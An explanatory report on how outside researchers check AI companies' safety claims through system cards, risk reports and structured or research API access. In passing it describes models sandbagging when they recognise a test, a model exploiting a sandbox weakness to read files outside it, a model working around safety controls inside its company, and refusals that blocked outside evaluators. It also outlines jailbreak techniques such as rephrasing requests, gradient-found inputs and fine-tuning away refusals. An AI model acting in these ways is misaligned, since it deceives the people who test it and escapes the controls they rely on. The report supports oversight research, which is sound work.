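# Published reports and direct access as ways for outsiders to scrutinize AI models

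## Reading a company's reports and testing its models

Companies that develop large AI models make safety claims about them, such as that a model gives a novice no serious help with a biological weapon, or that its safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them. Researchers, governments, customers and insurers can check these claims by reading what the company publishes about the model, or by testing the model and examining evidence from inside the company, on terms the company has agreed to.

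The company has usually run its own tests already. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why those tests are not enough. A developer's staff cannot foresee everything that other people will do with a system, and release deadlines can put pressure on its safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. As a warning, the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed after regulators had left too much of the certification to its maker. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that could supply the audits they recommend, so they have an interest of their own, but this does not reduce the developers' conflict of interest. One such organization is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It is a third-party evaluator, meaning that neither the developer nor the developer's customers employ it. Government institutes can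 fill the same role.

### What companies publish

Published disclosure is information about a model or its safety work that a company releases to everyone, in its own words. The most familiar form is the system card, which some companies call a model card. It is a report that comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers, among other topics, the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, its skill at attacking computer systems and its refusals of harmless requests, which Anthropic found to be rare. Some of the reported results are unfavorable. When Anthropic ran the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

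A risk report is a company's periodic argument about how large the risk from its models is. Companies often publish these reports with parts redacted. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, using a copy that contained five passages missing from the public version. An incident notice is a shorter statement in which a company describes something that has gone wrong, such as a break-in or a model acting beyond its permissions, and how it responded.

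Readers of these reports depend on what the company chose to measure and publish. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare recent models using their makers' reports and found that the companies often test different things. When two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell whether a company has softened or omitted a bad result, which is a more serious problem.

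Fuller publication would help only up to a point. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share all the relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This argument is convenient for a company, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much more scrutiny, accept a good deal of it. They propose that independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

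### How a way of releasing models became a way of scrutinizing them

The idea behind most such arrangements came from a years-long debate among researchers over whether developers should publish their models' weights or keep them secret. The weights are the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and retrain it, including to remove any safety features. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a middle option, in which people use the model through a controlled interaction but don't receive the model itself. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

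Shevlane starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. A developer can let outsiders use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Releasing part of the information works badly by comparison. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and got the complete chatbot. A developer also cannot take back a published file or stop its recipients from passing it on.

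OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was the main early example. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. Approved users sent text through an application programming interface (API) and got back the model's continuation. An API is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. OpenAI set rules on use, watched for violations and could cut off offenders. Limits on the number of requests could also make it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

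These measures protect the public from a model's users. But Shevlane acknowledged that if a company keeps its model private, outside researchers cannot find out what is wrong with it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's plain-language summary of the chapter, therefore describes structured access as a way to let people "use and study" a system, which would also help outsiders scrutinize the developer. Researchers had already measured GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through the API alone. Shevlane wanted companies to go further and give researchers special logins with deeper access than customers get, roughly what people now call a research API. An outsider might also write a tool for analyzing the model's internals, and the developer would run it on the private model and send back the results. The summary describes external audits as a natural complement to structured access.

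Two years later, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to auditing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that a sufficiently flexible interface would let an auditor run almost any analysis while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The developer would still control who could use the interface. Shevlane had anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, perhaps by requiring a minimum level of access for outside researchers. That safeguard depends on what rules are actually made, and without any, a company can block critics with the same controls it uses to block spammers.

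### Four kinds of access

How much a tester can learn depends on how much access the company gives to the model. Suppose a company is about to release a chat model, and a tester wants to know whether it could help a criminal break into a hospital's computer network. The model refuses when the tester asks directly for such help.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The tester can run standard sets of questions, or try to get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or putting it in a story. One harmful answer proves that the weakness exists, but a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Testers can also miss rare behavior when they repeat a single input. If the model gives a harmful answer to that input once in 10,000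 attempts, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never seeing one.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If the interface shows these probabilities for any text the tester chooses, the tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a harmful answer to get the chance that the model would write it, without having to generate answers until it appears. This figure covers only that exact wording, so the chance of a similar harmful answer in any wording is at least as high. Companies have a reason to hesitate to share these probabilities, since outsiders can also use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

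A tester with white-box access gets the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it handles an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. Usually the tester can also retrain the model. Gradients can guide an automated search for inputs that defeat the imagined model's refusal, often strings of gibberish that no human would think to type. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples may remove the refusal and expose whatever knowledge it was hiding. Activations can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can work out the user's politics from the activations, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them.

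Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model: training data, code, logs, internal test results and staff. The tester might learn that the training data included manuals on breaking into networks, or that the company's own testers got past the refusal a month earlier and the engineers patched only the one phrasing. This access does not by itself let anyone question the model, so it supplements the other kinds. It varies widely in strength, with full internal reports and transcripts at the strong end. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts a company's bare assurance about its internal results at the weak end, and cites a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

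Researchers define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues place retraining on the tester's own data under grey-box access. A list of what the tester could do is therefore more informative than the label.

### Refusals, hidden reasoning and models that recognize a test

Two other kinds of access matter a great deal, though neither involves a model's internals. The imagined model refused to help with the break-in, but the refusal doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. To find out, testers use a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals and filters reduced. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a version of GPT-5 to a panel of experts, who worked through biological scenarios they had devised. The experts then scored how much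 its guidance would help people like themselves and how much it would help a novice. If they had used the ordinary product, their scores would have reflected its refusals as well as its knowledge.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. OpenAI gave several outside organizations the full text for GPT-5 so that they could look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can lead to sandbagging or to unusually good behavior. According to Charnock and colleagues, the third-party evaluator Apollo Research was concerned that the low rate of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have reflected the model's awareness of the test and not how it would act elsewhere. A chain of thought can reveal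 such awareness if the model writes it down, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Two testers with the same kind of access can still be in very different positions. Much depends on the answers to five questions.

- Who chooses what the tester sees? Mostly the company does. OpenAI's default is to provide models and information that are public or close to it, with deeper access when an evaluation needs it. A newer practice, embedded evaluation, places outsiders inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, but in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) the company concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, the company names four organizations that it has let in. Mowshowitz (2026),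 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

- Which version of the model does the tester get? Developers go on changing a model until its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (copies saved partway through development) and the final candidates for launch. A tester who has only an early checkpoint may end up describing a model that nobody will use.

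- How long does the tester have? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators can run the tests they already own, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. More time has an awkward side effect: the model may change further between the start of the tests and the release.

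- Who may publish? Under the contract terms that OpenAI has made public, testers must submit their work for written approval before publication, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic had the right to veto the assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, out of concern for trade secrets.

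- Who can end the arrangement? Where no law requires access, the company can. It may never need to use that power, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has reason to be tactful. Brundage and colleagues observed in their survey of the field as of December 2025 that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### Where the two ways meet

The public often learns what outside testers found by reading a company's report. OpenAI puts summaries of outside assessments into its system cards. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states its view of how far the model can speed up AI research and adds: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." A reader learns from that sentence which way the results pointed, but not who ran the tests or how thorough they were. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards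 frequently left out the outside testers' methods, and that some did not name the testers. When a company reports private testing this way, readers still have to take its claims on trust, though the testing probably makes those claims better founded.

Outsiders can also use private access to check a published document. METR read a private version of the August 2026 report and extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It published the review alongside a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study's conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly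 what is missing and what METR concluded from it, but they cannot examine the evidence themselves.

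## Company system cards and how much they disclose

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block some requests about biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors, which followed on November 9.

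### What a current card contains

Nearly all of the September card consists of tests and their results. About 30 pages cover catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the model acting against its operators' wishes. Shorter chapters cover hacking, responses to harmful requests, and the model's behavior as an agent. The longest chapter, at almost 50 pages, is about alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Another 27 pages cover the model's possible welfare, and 40 cover its general abilities. Anthropic describes the training data and methods in three paragraphs. It says the data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, but it names no datasets and gives no amounts.

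Some of the findings are unflattering. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to. An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, to read files outside. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", in line with its August risk report.

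OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and covers much of the same ground in a different order. It also reports bad news. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules call Critical, and its chain of thought is a less reliable guide to misbehavior than its predecessor's. In the section on data and training, OpenAI devotes one sentence to where the data came from and describes the data only as "diverse datasets".

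### One claim about biological weapons

Anthropic's September card says that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which is the card's most important statement for biology. CB stands for chemical and biological, an area in which Anthropic has set two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and applies safeguards to match. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team working on a new weapon could use it in place of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

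Part of the evidence comes from experts in biology and chemistry, who used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. The spread among the chemists suggests that the ratings depend a good deal on who is asking the questions, and three people are too few to average out such differences.

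In a different exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours on a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant pathologists. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a plant pathologist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agree that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. This result fits Anthropic's conclusion least well, since CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts. But it is weak evidence, because there were only five teams, the task was defensive and ended with a plan on paper, and the specialists were not necessarily among the handful of world leaders that the threshold refers to.

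The automated tests for CB-2 came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with scores from an unexplained experiment. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set two benchmarks for the model's average score, one at the 75th percentile of these people and one at the level of the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person. In the other test, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and it outperformed Anthropic's chosen benchmark, a simple application of a specialized protein model.

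High scores on these tests do not trigger the threshold, because Anthropic regards such skills as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. This seems reasonable, since designing a sequence is an early step toward a weapon. The company's conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses that the experts noticed. The model had few new ideas, seldom challenged a bad plan, sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers, and confidently gave figures that turned out to be guesses. But Anthropic does not state what rating, or how many such ratings, would have changed its conclusion.

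Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the November card, in which Anthropic applied the same threshold to the next model. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." In that card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can see that the estimate nearly doubled, but they can't tell whether it is close to a limit.

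The Mythos 5.1 system card also makes it hard to tell which version of the model the testers used. In the summary of the chapter on catastrophic risks, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, the saved copy of the model that it released. Two pages later it explains that the experts mostly worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Only the automated CB-2 tests used the final version. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it relies on to place the model below the threshold are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version, so the released model may be a little closer to the threshold than the experts' ratings suggest. Anthropic concedes that this modestly reduces its confidence, though it has seen similar weaknesses in the final model.

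To check the claim properly, a reader would need transcripts of the experts' sessions, the scenarios they developed, an account of how the two snapshots differ, and a cutoff that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this, since the transcripts could help someone build a weapon and Dyno's sequences work as a test only while they stay unpublished. The missing cutoff is harder to excuse, because publishing one would reveal nothing dangerous.

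Outsiders also cannot simply repeat the tests on the public product, because its safeguards block many of the relevant questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not finish evaluating the earlier Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Outside experts and partners contributed to Anthropic's biology tests, but Anthropic alone drew the conclusion about CB-2.

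The September card includes a summary by an outside organization, METR, about the automation of AI research. METR (2026) reports receiving scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks the subject, and 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR was not paid and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording.

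The two organizations followed the same procedure for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations of that model to September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and they concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". By the time the card appeared, METR had published its longer study of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had seen much more internal information. METR refers readers to that study for its broader view, so anyone who read only the card got an older and less informed opinion from the same evaluator.

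### Scoring companies on disclosure

The best-known attempt to measure how much companies disclose overall is an annual index of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model (training data, labor, computing power), its properties and the tests its maker ran, and its use and effects on society.

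The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. Of the 13 companies they scored, seven submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled the information themselves. They used AI agents to help with the search, and a person reviewed everything the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices.

The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, perhaps because their customers ask more questions.

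| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Some of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies, such as Alibaba and xAI, that they had never scored before. A change in method also contributed a lot to the jump in 2024, when companies could for the first time earn points by disclosing new information in reports they wrote for the index. But changes in the index don't explain all of the decline. Every company in the middle group that also had a 2024 score lost points, with Meta down 29 and OpenAI down 14. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model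 in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the top three.

The topics companies disclosed least about included training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

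A high score on the index shows that a company has answered many questions, but not that its answers are true. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for Anthropic, the company got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can keep it out. The evidence on the sheet is Anthropic's own documentation. Anthropic got no point for its data processing methods, which it had described as "including deduplication and classification", because the scorers objected that the word "including" left the list open. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in the September 2026 card.

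One indicator covers how much the people who produce training data are paid, where they live and what protections they have. Under the guidance, a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it does not know. It is useful to learn that a company has not looked into the matter, but giving a point for this shows that the total score has little to do with good conduct.

The information a company discloses in a system card can be inaccurate. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5. It had written in the first version that the only puzzles it trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were those in the public training set, but it had also used puzzles from the public test set. Anthropic also replaced a chart's scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained. An outsider reading the first version had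 no obvious way to tell that the training disclosure was wrong.

### Gaps in reported test results

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that collects published test results from many sources and shows what information is missing from each. By June 2026 it held roughly 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

In the collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer or the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same kind of result, outsiders had supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and developers in none. These figures describe the collection's records, so a setting that a company mentions only deep in a long document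 may count as missing. That would make the gap look larger than it is, but someone comparing hundreds of models would have similar trouble finding the setting.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so there was no other result to compare it with. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A gap of that size is often as large as the improvement a company announces for a new model, and differences in setup alone can produce it.

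Reuel and colleagues also point out, as Campsie and colleagues did, that developers do not all report the same tests, so readers may not notice when one is missing. Sometimes a company does say that it has dropped a test and explains why. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions after recent models had nearly solved them. These reasons are sensible, but each change ends a series of scores that readers could have followed from one model to the next.

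Inconsistent model names also make results hard to compare. One source may list a result under "gpt-4", another under "gpt-4-0613" and a third under "OpenAI GPT-4", and it takes work to find out whether they tested the same model. Even within one company's cards, a name does not always refer to a fixed version. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch. If an older model has improved since its release, the new model's lead over it will look smaller than it would against the launch figures.

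A card can also report a number without the information readers need to interpret it. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did. If it made the model behave better, the audit's good results overstate how safe the model is in ordinary use. Readers cannot tell from the 43% alone how large that correction should be, or even its direction.

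### The case for publishing

Despite these gaps, a published card has an advantage over any private arrangement because people can read it without an application, a contract or an invitation. Mowshowitz published his commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card two days after its release, and cheema's critique followed a day later, neither needing Anthropic's approval. Such readers may also notice things the company's chosen testers missed or had no reason to look for.

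A card is also a record that people can hold the company to. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a sentence in the Claude Opus 4.6 card that had misstated a commitment from the Opus 4.5 card. The original commitment covered "all future frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but the new card had left out the word "frontier". That word gives the company room to decide that a particular model is not at the frontier and so not covered. Anyone with both cards can compare the wording and ask about the difference. On the same day Anthropic added links to a companion report on the risk of sabotage by the model. That report had just come out, at least four days after the card, so the first readers had to judge the release without it.

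Companies edit their cards after publishing them, so a card is not a fixed record. OpenAI listed six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in the four weeks after its publication. It corrected health results that a faulty setup had distorted, removed a chart that it thought confusing, and expanded on the limits of its alignment tests. The additions included a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Many people read a card in its first few days, and they would not have seen that warning. Listing changes is much better than making them without notice, but it is not a substitute for keeping the old version available.

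Published reports also cover matters that a tester could hardly discover by querying a model. According to Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls to finish a task when used inside the company, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases. An outside tester could easily miss behavior that rare, and would not learn how the model had acted inside Anthropic.

In the first version of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, for instance by designing specialized chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. It added that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." A tester who sent such requests would have received weaker answers and had little way to tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had limited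 it. Two days after publication, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the card's list of changes that it had altered how these safeguards behave and rewritten the passages about them. The original wording survives in a reader's comment on a technology forum.

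## Research programmes that let outsiders query models

Readers of the Fable 5 card learned about a hidden restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it. To find such things themselves, outsiders have to query the model, usually through an API if the tests are large. Researchers began studying GPT-3 this way in 2020, through the API OpenAI ran for its customers. Shevlane's proposal for special research logins raised the question of what they should allow.

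In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to identify the least access a researcher needs for a given kind of safety work. If a company gives less access than this, it prevents useful research, and if it gives more, it takes an avoidable risk that its model will be misused or leaked.

### What researchers need from an interface

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published AI research to see what kinds of model access it relied on, and interviewed researchers about how access affected their work. They sorted the kinds of access into five categories.

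| Category | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, see the probabilities of tokens, choose how the model picks among them |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on examples, with rewards or toward a goal the researcher defines |
| Inspecting | Look at the model's weights, activations and gradients |
| Modifying | Change the weights or activations and see what happens |
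| Additional information | Study the training data, copies saved during training, related models and technical descriptions |

Even the first category offers more than a chat window, because a program can send thousands of prompts and the researcher may be able to control how random the answers are. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities, so that a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T).

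Suppose a model's first token can begin only a refusal, with a logit of 2, or a harmful answer, with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the harmful answer has a probability of about 12%. This falls to about 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 27% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the model refuses every time. A tester who cannot see or change the temperature could report that a model always refuses, even though it would give the harmful answer about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1.

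Bucknall and Trager found that access to models considerably influenced what researchers chose to study. Some dropped projects because they could not get a suitable model. This was a particular problem for research on abilities that appear only in models above a certain size, since the small models that anyone can download lack those abilities.

Other researchers could run their experiments but could not explain the results. For example, a model might agree with whatever political opinion the user expresses. Someone who can query only the finished model can measure how often this happens. To find out where the behaviour came from, they would want to compare copies of the model with different amounts of fine-tuning, or models of several sizes that the company trained on the same data. Bucknall and Trager call such a collection a model family.

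Evaluations needed less access because most measured behavior. Sampling the model's outputs was often enough, though researchers preferred to fine-tune the model for the task first. The interviewees did not expect behavioral tests to remain sufficient. They agreed that mature methods for explaining a model's behavior from its internals would be especially valuable for judging safety, but disagreed about how attainable these methods were.

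The paper recommends that companies build research APIs with these features:

- clear information about which model the researcher is using, its size, its fine-tuning and its training data
- logits, and a choice of methods for picking tokens
- stable versions that remain available after the company releases newer models
- fine-tuning, with details of how the company's procedure works
- access to model families.

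Only sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects would need all of this, and the company would need strong information security. The list is a fairly modest request, since it leaves out inspecting and modifying the model's internals, which carry the greatest risk of a leak. Ordinary customers would also benefit from some of it, such as stable versions. If a company changes a model without changing its name, a second researcher who gets a different result cannot tell whether the first one made a mistake or the model changed.

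### What companies have offered

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied the policies of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection and interviewed outside researchers to examine what access the six developers actually provided. The Mozilla Foundation supported the study. They did most of the work in March and April 2024 and updated their survey of the companies that August.

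Many of the companies' APIs allowed sampling and fine-tuning, so researchers could already do much of the behavioral work that Bucknall and Trager describe. The companies did less well on the rest of the list. Most did not say clearly enough which version of a model a researcher was using, or did not keep versions stable. Researchers often had no access to model families or to base models, which are models before the fine-tuning that turns them into products. They often could not examine a model's filters separately from the model. Leading developers kept their training data private for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

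The developers also shared nothing about usage trends, which limits what even a very good test can establish. A researcher can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, but only the company knows whether ten people a week ask about that combination or ten thousand. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that companies support projects in which many users contribute data to researchers. Such projects would help, although people who volunteer their conversations may leave out the embarrassing ones.

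Cost was another barrier, because a serious study can require a great many queries. Some developers offered researchers subsidized API access, and Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that all developers do so. But the company decides who gets the subsidies, and Harrington and Vermeulen found that control over access let developers favor research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They also questioned whether the selection processes were well staffed and transparent enough for researchers to trust them.

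Access also depends on who counts as a researcher. Definitions in EU law center on universities and other research organizations that are nonprofit or have a recognized public-interest mission. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that such a definition can exclude groups that also campaign, which are common among those who study AI's effects on society. Campaigning groups have a strong motive to find faults. A company might reasonably worry that they will look only for bad news, but others can check their results if they publish their prompts and the model version.

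Seven of the eight recommendations in the Mozilla-backed study are for companies. They include better documentation of model versions and a structured program with deeper access to models and data. The eighth is that policymakers create a program in which an independent body manages researchers' access. Only this recommendation would stop companies from choosing their critics, and it is also the one they have least reason to adopt voluntarily.

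Unstable versions remain a problem, as OpenAI's warning in the GPT-6 Astra card shows.

Companies give much more to testers they invite. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes sharing early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own test results. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed to zero data retention, so it would not store what the testers sent and received. This is useful to anyone with a private set of test questions, because every query goes through the developer's servers and could otherwise end up in its training data. Subsidized credits pay for more queries but don't necessarily change what each query can reveal.

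### The risk of losing an account

Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break its terms of service. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a tester has to ask for that help, and the company's monitoring may be unable to tell the tester from a criminal. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies enforcing their terms could suspend or close researchers' accounts, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process.

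*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The underlying study covered seven companies at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to the brief, well-intentioned researchers had to either wait for approval from access programs that did not respond or go ahead without it and risk losing their accounts.

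This probably distorts the public evidence about models. Measuring a model's accuracy at arithmetic carries little risk for a researcher, but one who tries hundreds of ways to get past its safeguards is much more likely to lose an account, and may need that account for the rest of their work. The tests that companies' rules discourage most are therefore often the ones that would reveal the most serious weaknesses.

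The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish research done in good faith. To work well, it has to cover account loss as well as legal action, because a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone whose access the company has cut off. Some companies already had safe harbors in their programs for reporting security vulnerabilities, but Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that these were enough to stop legal risk from deterring research. They recommended broader protection, rules for disclosing flaws responsibly, and a fast appeals process for researchers.

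People with bad intentions may claim to be researchers. Companies can reduce this risk by setting conditions, such as telling the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it and not using the flaw against real people. It is harder to decide who should judge whether a researcher has met the conditions. If the company alone decides, an unwelcome critic has little more protection than before, which is a reason to have an independent body make the decisions, or at least hear appeals.

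Terms of service can also restrict research in less obvious ways. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. An outside group studying how well Claude can train other models might never intend to sell anything, but its experiments would closely resemble the prohibited activity.

### What ordinary queries can find

Even without access to a model's internals, outsiders can produce evidence that developers do not provide. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result. They keep the individual questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

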